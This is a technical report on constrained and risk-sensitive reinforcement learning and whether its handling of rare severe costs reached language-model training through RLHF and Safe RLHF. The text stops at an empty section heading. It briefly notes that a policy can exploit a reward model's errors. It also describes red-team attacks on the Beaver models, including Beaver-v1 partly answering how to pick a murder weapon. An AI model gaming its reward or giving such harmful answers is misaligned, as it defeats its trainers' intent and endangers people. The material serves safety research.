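# Constrained and Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning, and Whether Its Handling of Rare Severe Costs Reached Language Models

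## Average reward and rare severe costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Usually the aim is the highest average score. A program can score well on average even if a few attempts in a thousand end in disaster, and a smaller line of research, safe reinforcement learning, addresses this problem. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) define it as learning to maximise expected return in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters during learning, deployment, or both. Their examples come from robots, model helicopters and small simulated worlds. Since then, reinforcement learning has become a regular step in training language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants, and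 many of these models now act on files, databases and websites as well as write text. The question for this report is whether methods for handling rare severe harm have also been adopted in language models.

### States, actions and the average

Take a small robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the situation at a given moment, for instance whether the battery is high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, to wait, or to go back and recharge. After each action the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward: one point for every can, minus three if the battery dies and somebody has to carry the robot home. The policy is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, say a working day, and the return is the total reward of that day. (Many formulas also discount, so that later rewards count a little less.)

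A search on a low battery only sometimes succeeds, so the same policy gives different returns on different days. The standard objective is the expected return, the average over all the days the policy could produce. This objective does not forbid a flat battery, so if searching brings in enough cans, the best policy sometimes runs the battery down and loses the three points.

García and Fernández call this criterion risk-neutral because it depends only on the mean return and ignores the variance and the rest of the distribution. They illustrate this with a three-state example that Heger published in 1994. One policy has an expected return of 311 and another has 310, leaving out a discounted term that is the same for both, so the ordinary objective picks the first. That policy returns 44 in its worst case, while the other never returns less than 310.

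### Two policies with the same average

The can robot's score combines benefit and harm in one number. Constrained methods measure harm separately, as a cost. Suppose two policies earn the same reward. Policy A has a cost of 1 in every episode, like a robot that scuffs the floor a little on each run. Policy B has a cost of 0 in 99% of episodes and 100 in the remaining 1%, like a robot that leaves the floor spotless but knocks somebody down the stairs once in a hundred runs.

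| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in one episode | always 1 | 0 in 99% of episodes, 100 in 1% |
| Average cost, all episodes | 1 | 1 |
| Average cost, worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 20 |
| Average cost, worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 100 |

B's worst 5% of episodes average 20 because a fifth of them are accidents with a cost of 100 and the rest are clean runs with a cost of 0.

Subtracting the cost from the reward does not separate the two policies, since each loses 1 on average. If B earns 0.1 more reward, an ordinary learner prefers it. Testing can also miss the danger, because B has about a 60% chance of causing no accidents in 50 trial runs. It would then look better than A on every measure, even though it causes about 10,000 accidents over a million runs.

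### Four devices

A constrained Markov decision process limits the average harm a policy may do. The designer sets a number d, and the learner maximises reward among policies whose expected cost is at most d. This limit cannot separate A from B, because both have an expected cost of 1. The designer can separate them by counting only accidents, at a cost of 1 each. Expected cost is then the probability of an accident, which is 0 for A and 0.01 for B, so a limit of 0.001 rules out B. This works when someone has identified the accident beforehand. Checking that a policy meets the limit also takes many episodes, because 95% confidence that the accident rate is below one in a thousand requires about 3,000 in a row without an accident.

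Conditional value-at-risk measures how bad the bad cases are by averaging over the worst fraction α of episodes instead of all of them. A smaller α means more caution. B does worse at α = 5%, with 20 against 1, and the gap is wider at α = 1%. At α = 100% the measure is the plain average, and as α shrinks towards zero only the single worst outcome counts. A learner at that extreme can be too cautious. García and Fernández cite a 2003 test by Gaskett in which a worst-case learner was extremely pessimistic in a simulated world with a cliff.

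A shield can leave the objective unchanged. It sits outside the policy, checks each proposed action, and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. If all of B's accidents come from one recognisable act, such as passing the top of the stairs at speed, a shield against that act can reduce B's cost to 0 and make B the better policy. If they come from a series of steps that each look ordinary, the shield may not block any of them. Shielding is attractive partly because it can handle safety separately from reward. The method in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the dynamics that affect safety from those that affect reward.

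Safe exploration concerns what happens during learning. A learner has to try actions to find out what they do, and a common rule is to take a random action some fixed share of the time. García and Fernández point out that most rules of this sort don't account for risk, so learning can cause accidents even if the final policy is harmless. A learner that has never had an accident also has no data on how to avoid one, so outside knowledge helps. The winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition used an evolutionary method whose starting population included neural networks that copied error-free teachers. This sped up learning and indirectly reduced crashes, although the competition scored only performance after the learning phase.

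### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far, so it is already a policy. *VinePPO* (2024) treats the prompt as the starting state, each token as an action, and the complete response as an episode. The next state is the old text with the new token added, so the environment adds no randomness.

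The reward is usually one score for the whole response, given at the end. It can come from a program, such as one that runs tests on code, or from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which responses people prefer. Training against such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models this way. The team first fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made answers that scored better than expected more likely.

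The objective in that last step goes back to Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. For a prompt x and a response y, the training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, and ρ is a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. The logarithm is positive when training has made a response more likely and negative when it has made it less likely. Its average over the trained model's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' distributions differ, and β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. β is typically small. The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, and 0.0325 with the larger reward models.

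Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the model near the kind of text for which the reward model is valid and to encourage varied responses. In the style tasks, it also helps keep the text coherent and on topic. In one of their tasks, which rewarded positive sentiment, they expected optimisation without the penalty to end in incoherent text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, justifies the penalty because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

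Both terms are averages, and *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) explicitly describes the objective as average reward subject to a KL penalty. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in 10,000 responses. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million episodes, in batches of 512 for summarisation. About 200 such answers would appear in the whole run, and 19 batches in 20 would contain none. Together, they would lower the average reward by a ten-thousandth of whatever the reward model deducts for one such answer.

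The size of the deduction is also a weak point. In InstructGPT, the difference between two responses' scores represents the log odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. The scale therefore measures how reliably people prefer a response, and severity affects it only by making that preference more reliable. If a rude answer and an answer that gets somebody killed each lose to a good one 99 times in 100, both belong 4.6 points below it. It is not obvious where Policy B's cost of 100 would fall on that scale.

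The InstructGPT team also had labellers put helpfulness first when ranking responses for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. In those evaluations, labellers flagged faults such as harmful advice and content that encourages violence or self-harm. Apart from a few more common categories, such as made-up facts, the faults were too rare for the team to find statistically significant differences between models, so the evaluations could not show whether training had reduced these rare faults.

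The KL penalty does not solve this problem, because it depends on how much training changes the probabilities of responses, regardless of how harmful they are. A harmful response that is as likely after training as before adds nothing to the penalty. If training raises a harmful response's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, the KL divergence grows by less than 0.0005, and at β = 0.05 the penalty grows by less than 0.000025.

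### From chat to agents

In chat training, the episode ends with the response. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats chat training as a single-step decision problem, in which the model receives a prompt, gives a response and gets a score. The paper counts the whole response as one action, while the token-by-token account counts each token as an action, but the training is the same. Any harm a chat response does happens after the episode ends, through the person who reads it.

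A language-model agent acts over many steps and sees only part of the state. Some of its actions are text, which leaves the environment unchanged in the scheme of Zhang and colleagues. Others are tool calls, which can fetch information or change the environment. In *ProgAgent* (2026), the part of the state that tool calls may modify contains databases and workspace files. Severe costs can therefore arise in the middle of an episode, before anyone has read a final answer, and an early mistake can make every later step worse. This setting is much closer to the can robot than chat is.

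The reward has mostly not followed. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) trains on only the final reward of each run, and *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) rewards the agent at the end, for completing the task. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does reward single steps, giving a reward for each completed command in its example of a text adventure game. The general formula in Zhang and colleagues gives a reward for finishing the task or making progress towards it, and zero otherwise. Under that formula, an agent that deletes a colleague's files on the way to a correct result receives the same reward as one that leaves them alone, unless the designer has included the deletion in the reward. The objective is again the expected sum of rewards. Zhang and colleagues exclude reinforcement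 learning for the refusal of harmful requests from their survey. This is reasonable for a survey of more than five hundred works, but it suggests how separately people have studied capable agents and harmless ones.

### What would count as carrying over

A technique from constrained or risk-sensitive reinforcement learning can reach language models with its mathematics intact. In that case, developers measure harm as a separate cost and train under a stated limit on it, or they optimise the average of the worst fraction of outputs. Developers can also pursue the same purpose with different mathematics. To prevent rare disasters, they may add a heavy penalty to a single blended reward or put a classifier in front of the model's tools, without ever specifying a limit or a worst fraction. Or they may use neither the formula nor any substitute for it when they train or run the model. The answer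 may differ between a research prototype and a model that millions of people use, so it matters where a technique is used.

A formula that resembles one from constrained reinforcement learning does not necessarily limit harm. In some of their runs, Ziegler and colleagues varied β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. They raised it by at most 2% per update when the KL divergence was above a target, and lowered it in the same way when the divergence was below. Constrained reinforcement learning uses a very similar rule to adjust its Lagrange multiplier, the weight it puts on harm, which rises when cost exceeds the limit and falls when cost is below it. But the KL divergence measures distance from a reference model, not harm, so the rule Ziegler and colleagues used is not a cost limit. Most recent implementations had also switched to a fixed β by the time of *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

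## Cost limits for simulated robots: constrained policy optimisation and Safety Gym

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), each step returns a cost as well as a reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the problem as follows, after a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, with d as the limit on expected cost:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected return of policy π, and J_C(π) is its expected total cost over an episode, usually with later steps discounted. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. If the problem is small and the designer knows exactly how the environment responds to each action, linear programming can find the best policy. A robot with dozens of sensor readings and a neural network as its policy makes the problem too large for this method, so the learner has to approximate the best policy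 by trial and error.

### The price of cost

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a warehouse by two routes. The fast one earns a reward of 10 but has a cost of 4 because it runs close to people. The slow one earns a reward of 4 and has no cost. The limit on expected cost is 1.

If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, it earns 4 + 6p on average, at an average cost of 4p. The limit caps p at 1/4, so the best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time and earns 5.5 on average. The robot has to randomise to achieve this. An ordinary decision problem always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but a problem with a cost limit may not.

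The usual way to handle the limit is to turn it into a price. The Lagrangian subtracts from the return a charge λ for each unit of expected cost above the limit:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The penalty per unit of cost, λ, is the Lagrange multiplier. For the warehouse, L equals 4 + λ + p(6 − 4λ). When λ is below 1.5, the last term is positive, so the learner does best by always taking the fast route, and when λ is above 1.5, it does best by always taking the slow one. The routes tie at 1.5 because the fast one brings 6 more reward for 4 more cost, or 1.5 extra reward per unit of extra cost.

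Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the classic method adjusts it during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (measured cost − d))

with η as a step size. Take η = 0.2, start λ at 0, and let the learner find the best route for each price. It takes the fast route for three updates while λ climbs to 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. At 1.8 the slow route is better. Cost is now 1 below the limit, so λ slips to 1.6 and then to 1.4, where the fast route pays again. One update on the fast route pushes λ to 2.0, three updates on the slow route bring it back to 1.4, and the cycle repeats for ever.

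Over a full cycle, the average cost is exactly 1 and the average reward is exactly 5.5, which are the correct values. But the learner never has the right policy at any point in the cycle. If training stops after an update on the fast route, the finished robot incurs four times the permitted cost.

A neural network changes gradually, which smooths the swings but doesn't remove them. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain these swings using control engineering. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising while cost is above the limit and peaks only when cost has fallen to the limit. The penalty is then heaviest just when it should ease off, so cost overshoots and falls below the limit. In their plots of a simulated four-legged robot, the cost and multiplier curves run a quarter of a cycle apart throughout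 training.

### What the zero-duality-gap result guarantees

For any fixed multiplier λ ≥ 0, the best achievable value of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best return within the limit. In the warehouse example, that value is 10 at λ = 0, 7 at λ = 1, 5.5 at λ = 1.5 and 6 at λ = 2. The lowest of these upper bounds, 5.5, equals the best return within the limit, so the difference between them, called the duality gap, is zero.

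If the robot had to choose one route and keep to it, the best permitted return would be 4, from the slow route, but the lowest bound would still be 5.5, a gap of 1.5. A learner that searches for the right penalty on cost would then be solving a different problem from the one the designer posed.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that CMDPs don't have this defect, even though they are not convex problems, the class for which such a result would be expected. Their proof describes each policy by the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and for any two policies there is a third whose shares are a blend of theirs, just as the quarter-time policy blends the two routes. The best return as a function of the cost limit therefore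 has no dents, and every point on it has a matching price.

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition). The slow route meets this condition when the limit is 1. If the limit is zero and costs can't be negative, no policy can keep its cost strictly below the limit, so the theorem doesn't cover a requirement of zero accidents.

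The theorem also covers every possible policy, including those with any kind of randomisation. Paternain and colleagues show that for a neural network that can imitate any policy to within an error ε, the loss is proportional to ε, with a factor that grows as the learner looks further ahead. They concede that most policy networks in the literature are less flexible, since they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. When steering between a route on the left and one on the right, such a network can choose a direction and add some noise, but it can't go left a quarter of the time and right otherwise.

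Convergence also requires the learning algorithm to come close to the best policy for every penalty weight. They tested this on a small grid with two bridges. The shorter route to the goal crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When they computed the best path exactly for each weight, the gap effectively vanished. With a single learning step per weight, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. With very coarse policies, it could not learn the task.

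According to *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the theorem means that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. That seems too optimistic. Even with the optimal multiplier of 1.5, the warehouse learner is indifferent between all mixtures, and nothing in the penalised reward leads it to choose a quarter. The theorem can also fail when a policy must work across a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) contains a worked example in which the duality gap is zero for a single environment and positive for a range of them. A robot that trains in a simulator and works in a real building is closer to having a range of environments.

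### Constrained policy optimisation

The multiplier method is meant to produce a policy within the limit only at the end of training. Achiam and colleagues wanted every intermediate policy to stay near the limit too. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), computes a new multiplier from scratch at each update.

1. The current policy runs for a batch of episodes. From these the algorithm estimates how a small change in the network's parameters θ would affect return (the gradient g) and cost (the gradient b), and how far the current cost is above the limit (the number c, which is negative if there is slack).
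2. The algorithm sets a trust region around the current policy. The new policy may differ from the old one by an average KL divergence of at most δ. The estimates come from states that the old policy visited, so they are reliable only for policies that behave much like it.
3. Within the trust region it treats return and cost as straight-line functions of θ. The cost limit becomes c + b·(θ − θ_old) ≤ 0. The algorithm maximises the estimated gain in return subject to this inequality and the trust region, which requires solving for only one multiplier per cost limit and one for the trust region.
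4. It checks the proposed step against the sampled data and shortens it until the estimated cost respects the limit.
5. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no point in the trust region would repair it, the algorithm takes a recovery step. It ignores reward and moves in the direction that lowers cost fastest, as far as the trust region allows.

Since CPO carries no multiplier over from one update to the next, there is no accumulated penalty to overshoot. It also comes with a bound on how far one update can break the limit:

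J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. If a step can cost at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below roughly 0.07. The bound also applies to the exact update, but the algorithm only approximates that update. Achiam and colleagues therefore added a safety margin, an extra cost equal to a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state.

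"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested CPO on a simulated point that slides on a plane, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area, and in another it gathered apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept cost close to the limit in all the tests. The multiplier method usually met the limit eventually but exceeded it during training. With the ant it looked safe until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could substantially reduce the return.

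Fixed penalties did even worse. On the ant's circle task, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost produced a policy that earned reward but incurred very high costs, while a penalty of 5 produced one that never learned to earn any reward.

### Safety Gym

In 2019 *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, tested CPO on a harder set of simulated environments called Safety Gym. Each environment gives a robot a task and separately records its unsafe acts. The robot is a point, a small wheeled car or a four-legged machine called Doggo. It has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box into place. Depending on the environment, it must also avoid circular danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't memorise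 a safe path.

Safety Gym has 18 environments with hazards and nine without, for debugging the task alone. Each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and any other step has a cost of 0. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the experiments set a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode, so a compliant robot may spend an average of 2.5% of its steps in unsafe interactions.

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two standard algorithms that ignore cost, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), and with versions of both that use a Lagrange multiplier. (OpenAI later used PPO to train InstructGPT.) They trained the point and car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs each. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, relative to unconstrained PPO.

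| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost over the whole of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The simple multiplier methods came close to satisfying the cost limit, while CPO exceeded it in nearly every environment. This contradicted the 2017 result, although Achiam co-wrote both papers. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failures to approximation errors that matter more in harder environments. They also left out the learned safety margin that CPO used in 2017 and tuned all the algorithms by hand, so the table may not show the best performance of any of them.

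Under the cost limit, the multiplier methods kept a quarter to a third of the return, and with the Doggo robot they kept almost none (0.00 for PPO and 0.05 for TRPO). No algorithm in the comparison learned to make Doggo walk safely, although unconstrained learners could make it walk and constrained ones could steer the Point robot safely.

The last column of the table measures safety during learning. Some earlier studies had compared learning curves by eye, and others had counted unsafe events throughout training. Ray and colleagues divided the total cost over all of training by the number of steps. Training episodes meet the limit on average if this cost rate is at most 25/1,000, or 0.025. They acknowledge that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one, but they chose the measure because a lower rate means fewer unsafe events.

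Even an agent that exactly meets the target cost rate takes 250,000 unsafe steps in every 10 million. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post announcing the release, gave as its ideal a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. The algorithms in the comparison don't learn that way. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that standard methods of this kind have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Later research has paid uneven attention to unsafe events during training. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies compare only the return and cost of the final policy.

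### The case for limits over penalties

Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. They argued that an engineer can specify how often a robot may enter a danger zone, but cannot know which penalty will produce that frequency before running the algorithm. A penalty that is too low leaves the robot unsafe and one that is too high leaves it useless, as happened to the ant with penalties of 1 and 5. A fixed penalty also does not ensure that the robot behaves acceptably during training.

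A cost limit also reflects the fact that once a system is safe enough, lowering its cost further brings no useful gain. A weighted sum of objectives keeps rewarding lower cost as long as the weight on cost is positive.

They also responded to the main objection from AI alignment research, that constraints only move the problem, because somebody still has to write the cost function and a mistake there is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. They answered that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn reward functions, and that separate rules about what not to do should be easier to reuse. A rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next. They did not test this conjecture, but Safe RLHF later took a similar approach, fitting a separate cost model to human judgements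 of a language model's answers. One of their examples of where safety matters was a question-answering system that gives false advice in a medical emergency.

The argument for separating reward from cost looks sound, because a combined score can be the same for a robot that failed its task and one that hurt somebody. The argument about knowing the limit in advance is weaker in practice, because a limit of 25 unsafe steps is a convention of the benchmark, and the choice matters a great deal.

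### Steadier multipliers

After Safety Gym, much of the work went into the multiplier itself. Stooke and colleagues replaced the simple accumulating rule with one borrowed from industrial controllers, known as PID for its proportional, integral and derivative parts:

λ = max(0, K_P · excess + K_I · accumulated excess + K_D · latest rise in cost)

The excess is the current cost minus the limit, and each K value sets the strength of one term. The middle term is the old rule. The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess, which damps the oscillations. The derivative term responds to rising cost, even when it is still under the limit. Stooke and colleagues reported much smaller oscillations and the best results on Safety Gym up to that time.

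*Saute RL* (2022), however, compares several constrained methods and reports no significant difference between the PID rule and the classic one, even after considerable tuning. Sensitivity to settings is a common complaint. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), an oscillating multiplier visibly disturbed the learning curves, and results depended on the multiplier's learning rate. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark suite that keeps the limit of 25, gives a similar warning, and its learning rates for the multiplier range from 0.035 for some algorithms to 0.78 for another.

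The most systematic comparison is by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four about navigation and four about running under a speed limit. On each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to find the best return available at each level of cost. They then compared the classic rule and the PID rule with the best fixed multiplier, at two cost limits per task and with ten runs each. The study took 2,480 training runs.

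Neither rule was consistently better. Which one did well depended on the task and the cost limit, because the trade-off between reward and cost varies. In the warehouse, each unit of permitted cost adds 1.5 units of reward at every limit, so the right Lagrange multiplier is always the same. In the simulated tasks, the reward gained per unit of cost changes with the limit, and a limit that barely matters on one task can be severe on another. A result at a single limit of 25 is therefore weak evidence of how a method would do at 10. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a newer controller that includes the classic and PID rules as special cases, so far tested only in simulation.

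### A limit on the average and the tail

All of these methods control expected cost. In the warehouse, the best policy breaks the limit of 1 in a quarter of episodes, but it still satisfies the constraint because a cost of 4 in those episodes and 0 in the rest averages exactly 1.

An average limit constrains the tail a little. If the average cost is at most 25, no more than 5% of episodes can have a cost of 500 or above, because those episodes alone would bring the average to 25. But, as with policies A and B earlier, the limit doesn't distinguish a Safety Gym robot that is unsafe at all 1,000 steps in 2.5% of episodes from one that spends 25 steps at the edge of a danger zone in every episode. Every unsafe step also counts as 1, however severe it is.

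Rare accidents cause a further problem for the multiplier. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps for the point and the car, which is 30 episodes. An accident that happens once in 1,000 episodes is missing from 97% of such batches. In those batches the measured cost is below the limit, so the multiplier falls. The benchmark doesn't show this problem because its hazards are common enough for the learner to meet them all the time.

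The CMDP framework can accommodate stricter limits. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability of exceeding a given cost, on the conditional value-at-risk of cost, and on the expected cost in each state separately. A worst-case critic is one way to impose such a limit. An ordinary critic is a network that predicts the average future cost from a given state. A worst-case critic also estimates how widely that cost can vary, and the learner applies the limit to the high end of the range.

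*Saute RL* goes further and aims to keep every episode within the limit with probability one. It adds the cost budget remaining in the current episode to the state, and each cost reduces this number. The robot receives its normal reward while some budget is left and a large penalty at every step once it is gone. An ordinary algorithm can then train on the enlarged problem without a multiplier. The state needs the extra number because a robot next to a danger zone should act differently when its budget is intact than when nothing is left, and without the number the two situations look identical.

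Stricter limits reduce reward. In the warehouse, the limit on average cost allows a return of 5.5. Limiting the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes to 1 allows the fast route only 1.25% of the time, for a return of 4.075. Limiting the cost of every episode to 1 rules out the fast route, and the return is 4.

The loss of reward was much smaller in the simulated car task below. The table shows results from training episodes. The 90% and 99% columns give the costs that 90% and 99% of episodes did not exceed.

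| Method | Task return | Mean cost | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO with classic multiplier | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| TRPO with PID multiplier | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Multiplier on conditional value-at-risk | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The PID multiplier had the lowest mean cost of the three methods that limit the average, but the worst 99% figure of all six, higher even than with no constraint. The comparison covers one task and comes from the developers of a competing method, but the result is what we would expect if the objection is right. Sauté lost about 5% of the return, well within the spread between episodes.

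Its mean cost is still above zero, although at least 99% of its episodes had no cost. The remaining episodes, at most 1%, must therefore have averaged 22 or more, about as much as a typical episode with no constraint. The probability-one guarantee applies to the exact solution of the enlarged problem, which a neural network still in training only approximates.

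## Cost limits for language models: Safe RLHF

In 2019 Ray and colleagues suggested that designers could learn a cost function from human judgements instead of writing it by hand. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University tried this on a language model in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They kept the constrained problem from robotics and used a Lagrange multiplier to train a chat model to be as helpful as possible under a limit on harm. Most later work on cost limits for language models starts from this method, and much of it reuses the team's data, starting model or cost models.

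### Separate labels for help and harm

Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and warns of the legal consequences, and another gives a complete, well-organised reply. The full reply is more helpful and the refusal is less harmful, so a labeller who can only pick the better answer has to decide for themselves how much each quality counts.

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, where safe meant no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech, financial crime, terrorism and child abuse. The crowdworkers then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The scheme comes from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset by many of the same researchers, who also used it for an early run of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier.

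Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the workers' labels somewhat more consistent. Workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. They still disagreed about safety roughly a third of the time.

The team fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings, much as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The cost model had to learn something more. Rankings fix only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a limit needs a meaningful zero. The safe and unsafe labels supply it. During training, the team imagined an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. The cost model learns to score unsafe answers above this imaginary answer and safe ones below it, under the formula

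P(answer y to prompt x is unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−C(y,x)))

A cost of 0 means an even chance that the answer is unsafe, a cost of 2 means an 88% chance, and a cost of −3 means a 5% chance. The sign therefore marks an answer as harmful (positive) or harmless (negative).

### The limit and its multiplier

The team's first formulation was strict. It maximised average reward, subject to C(y,x) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response the model might give. Nobody can check every response, and Dai and colleagues judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced the requirement with a limit on the average:

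maximise E[R(y,x)] subject to E[C(y,x)] ≤ t

Here t is the limit, which was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Both averages are taken over the training prompts and the model's own responses. The objective also included the usual KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1.

The Lagrangian is the same as for robots, but the update of the multiplier works on its logarithm:

ln λ ← ln λ + α λ (average cost − t)

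The average cost is a moving average of recent scores, and α is a step size, 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 afterwards. Because of the logarithm, λ can never reach zero. The step also shrinks as λ falls. If the average cost is 2 above the limit and α is 0.04, one update raises λ from 1 to about 1.08, but from 0.1 only to 0.1008. At 0.1, λ therefore rises about a hundred times more slowly than at 1, which matters if the model becomes harmful again late in training.

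### Three rounds on a 7B model

The Safe RLHF team started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter chat model that Stanford researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples. They chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers, often to the same prompt. In each round they sampled three to six answers per prompt from the current model, had workers label them, fitted new reward and cost models, and trained the chat model again. They called the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3.

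Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added the successful attacks to the prompts. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 said it could not answer, but then described which knives and guns would be suitable. Beaver-v3 refused and gave no such advice.

Judges compared the models' answers in pairs, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Beaver-v3's gains over Alpaca-7B were as follows.

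| Quality | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +245 | +364 |
| Harmlessness | +268 | +238 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 238 points means winning about 80% of comparisons, and a lead of 364 points means winning about 89%. Workers also marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

This is a large improvement, but many of the test prompts were written or chosen to provoke harm, so 2.45% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Each round also brought new prompts and labels, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the cost limit alone.

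Two comparisons come closer to isolating the method's effect. In the first, the team relabelled the first-round answers with a single overall preference and ran conventional RLHF. Helpfulness rose considerably, but harmlessness rose much less than with Safe RLHF. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset paper, also reports that separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness gave clearly better results on both. Both comparisons changed the labels and the training method together, so either could explain the gain.

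The other comparison kept the separate reward and cost models but trained on R − νC, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Weights of 0.5 and below, and of 5 and above, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but improved the model less than Safe RLHF, judging by GPT-4's comparisons of each model with Alpaca-7B.

Dai and colleagues take this as evidence for adjusting the balance during training. The zero-duality-gap result suggests a more modest reading, that a fixed weight between the ones they tried might have done as well. They tried seven weights spread over four orders of magnitude, a much coarser search than the one Spoor and colleagues ran on robots. The clear advantage of adjusting the multiplier is that the search for a weight happens within a single run.

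### From a sensor to a learned score

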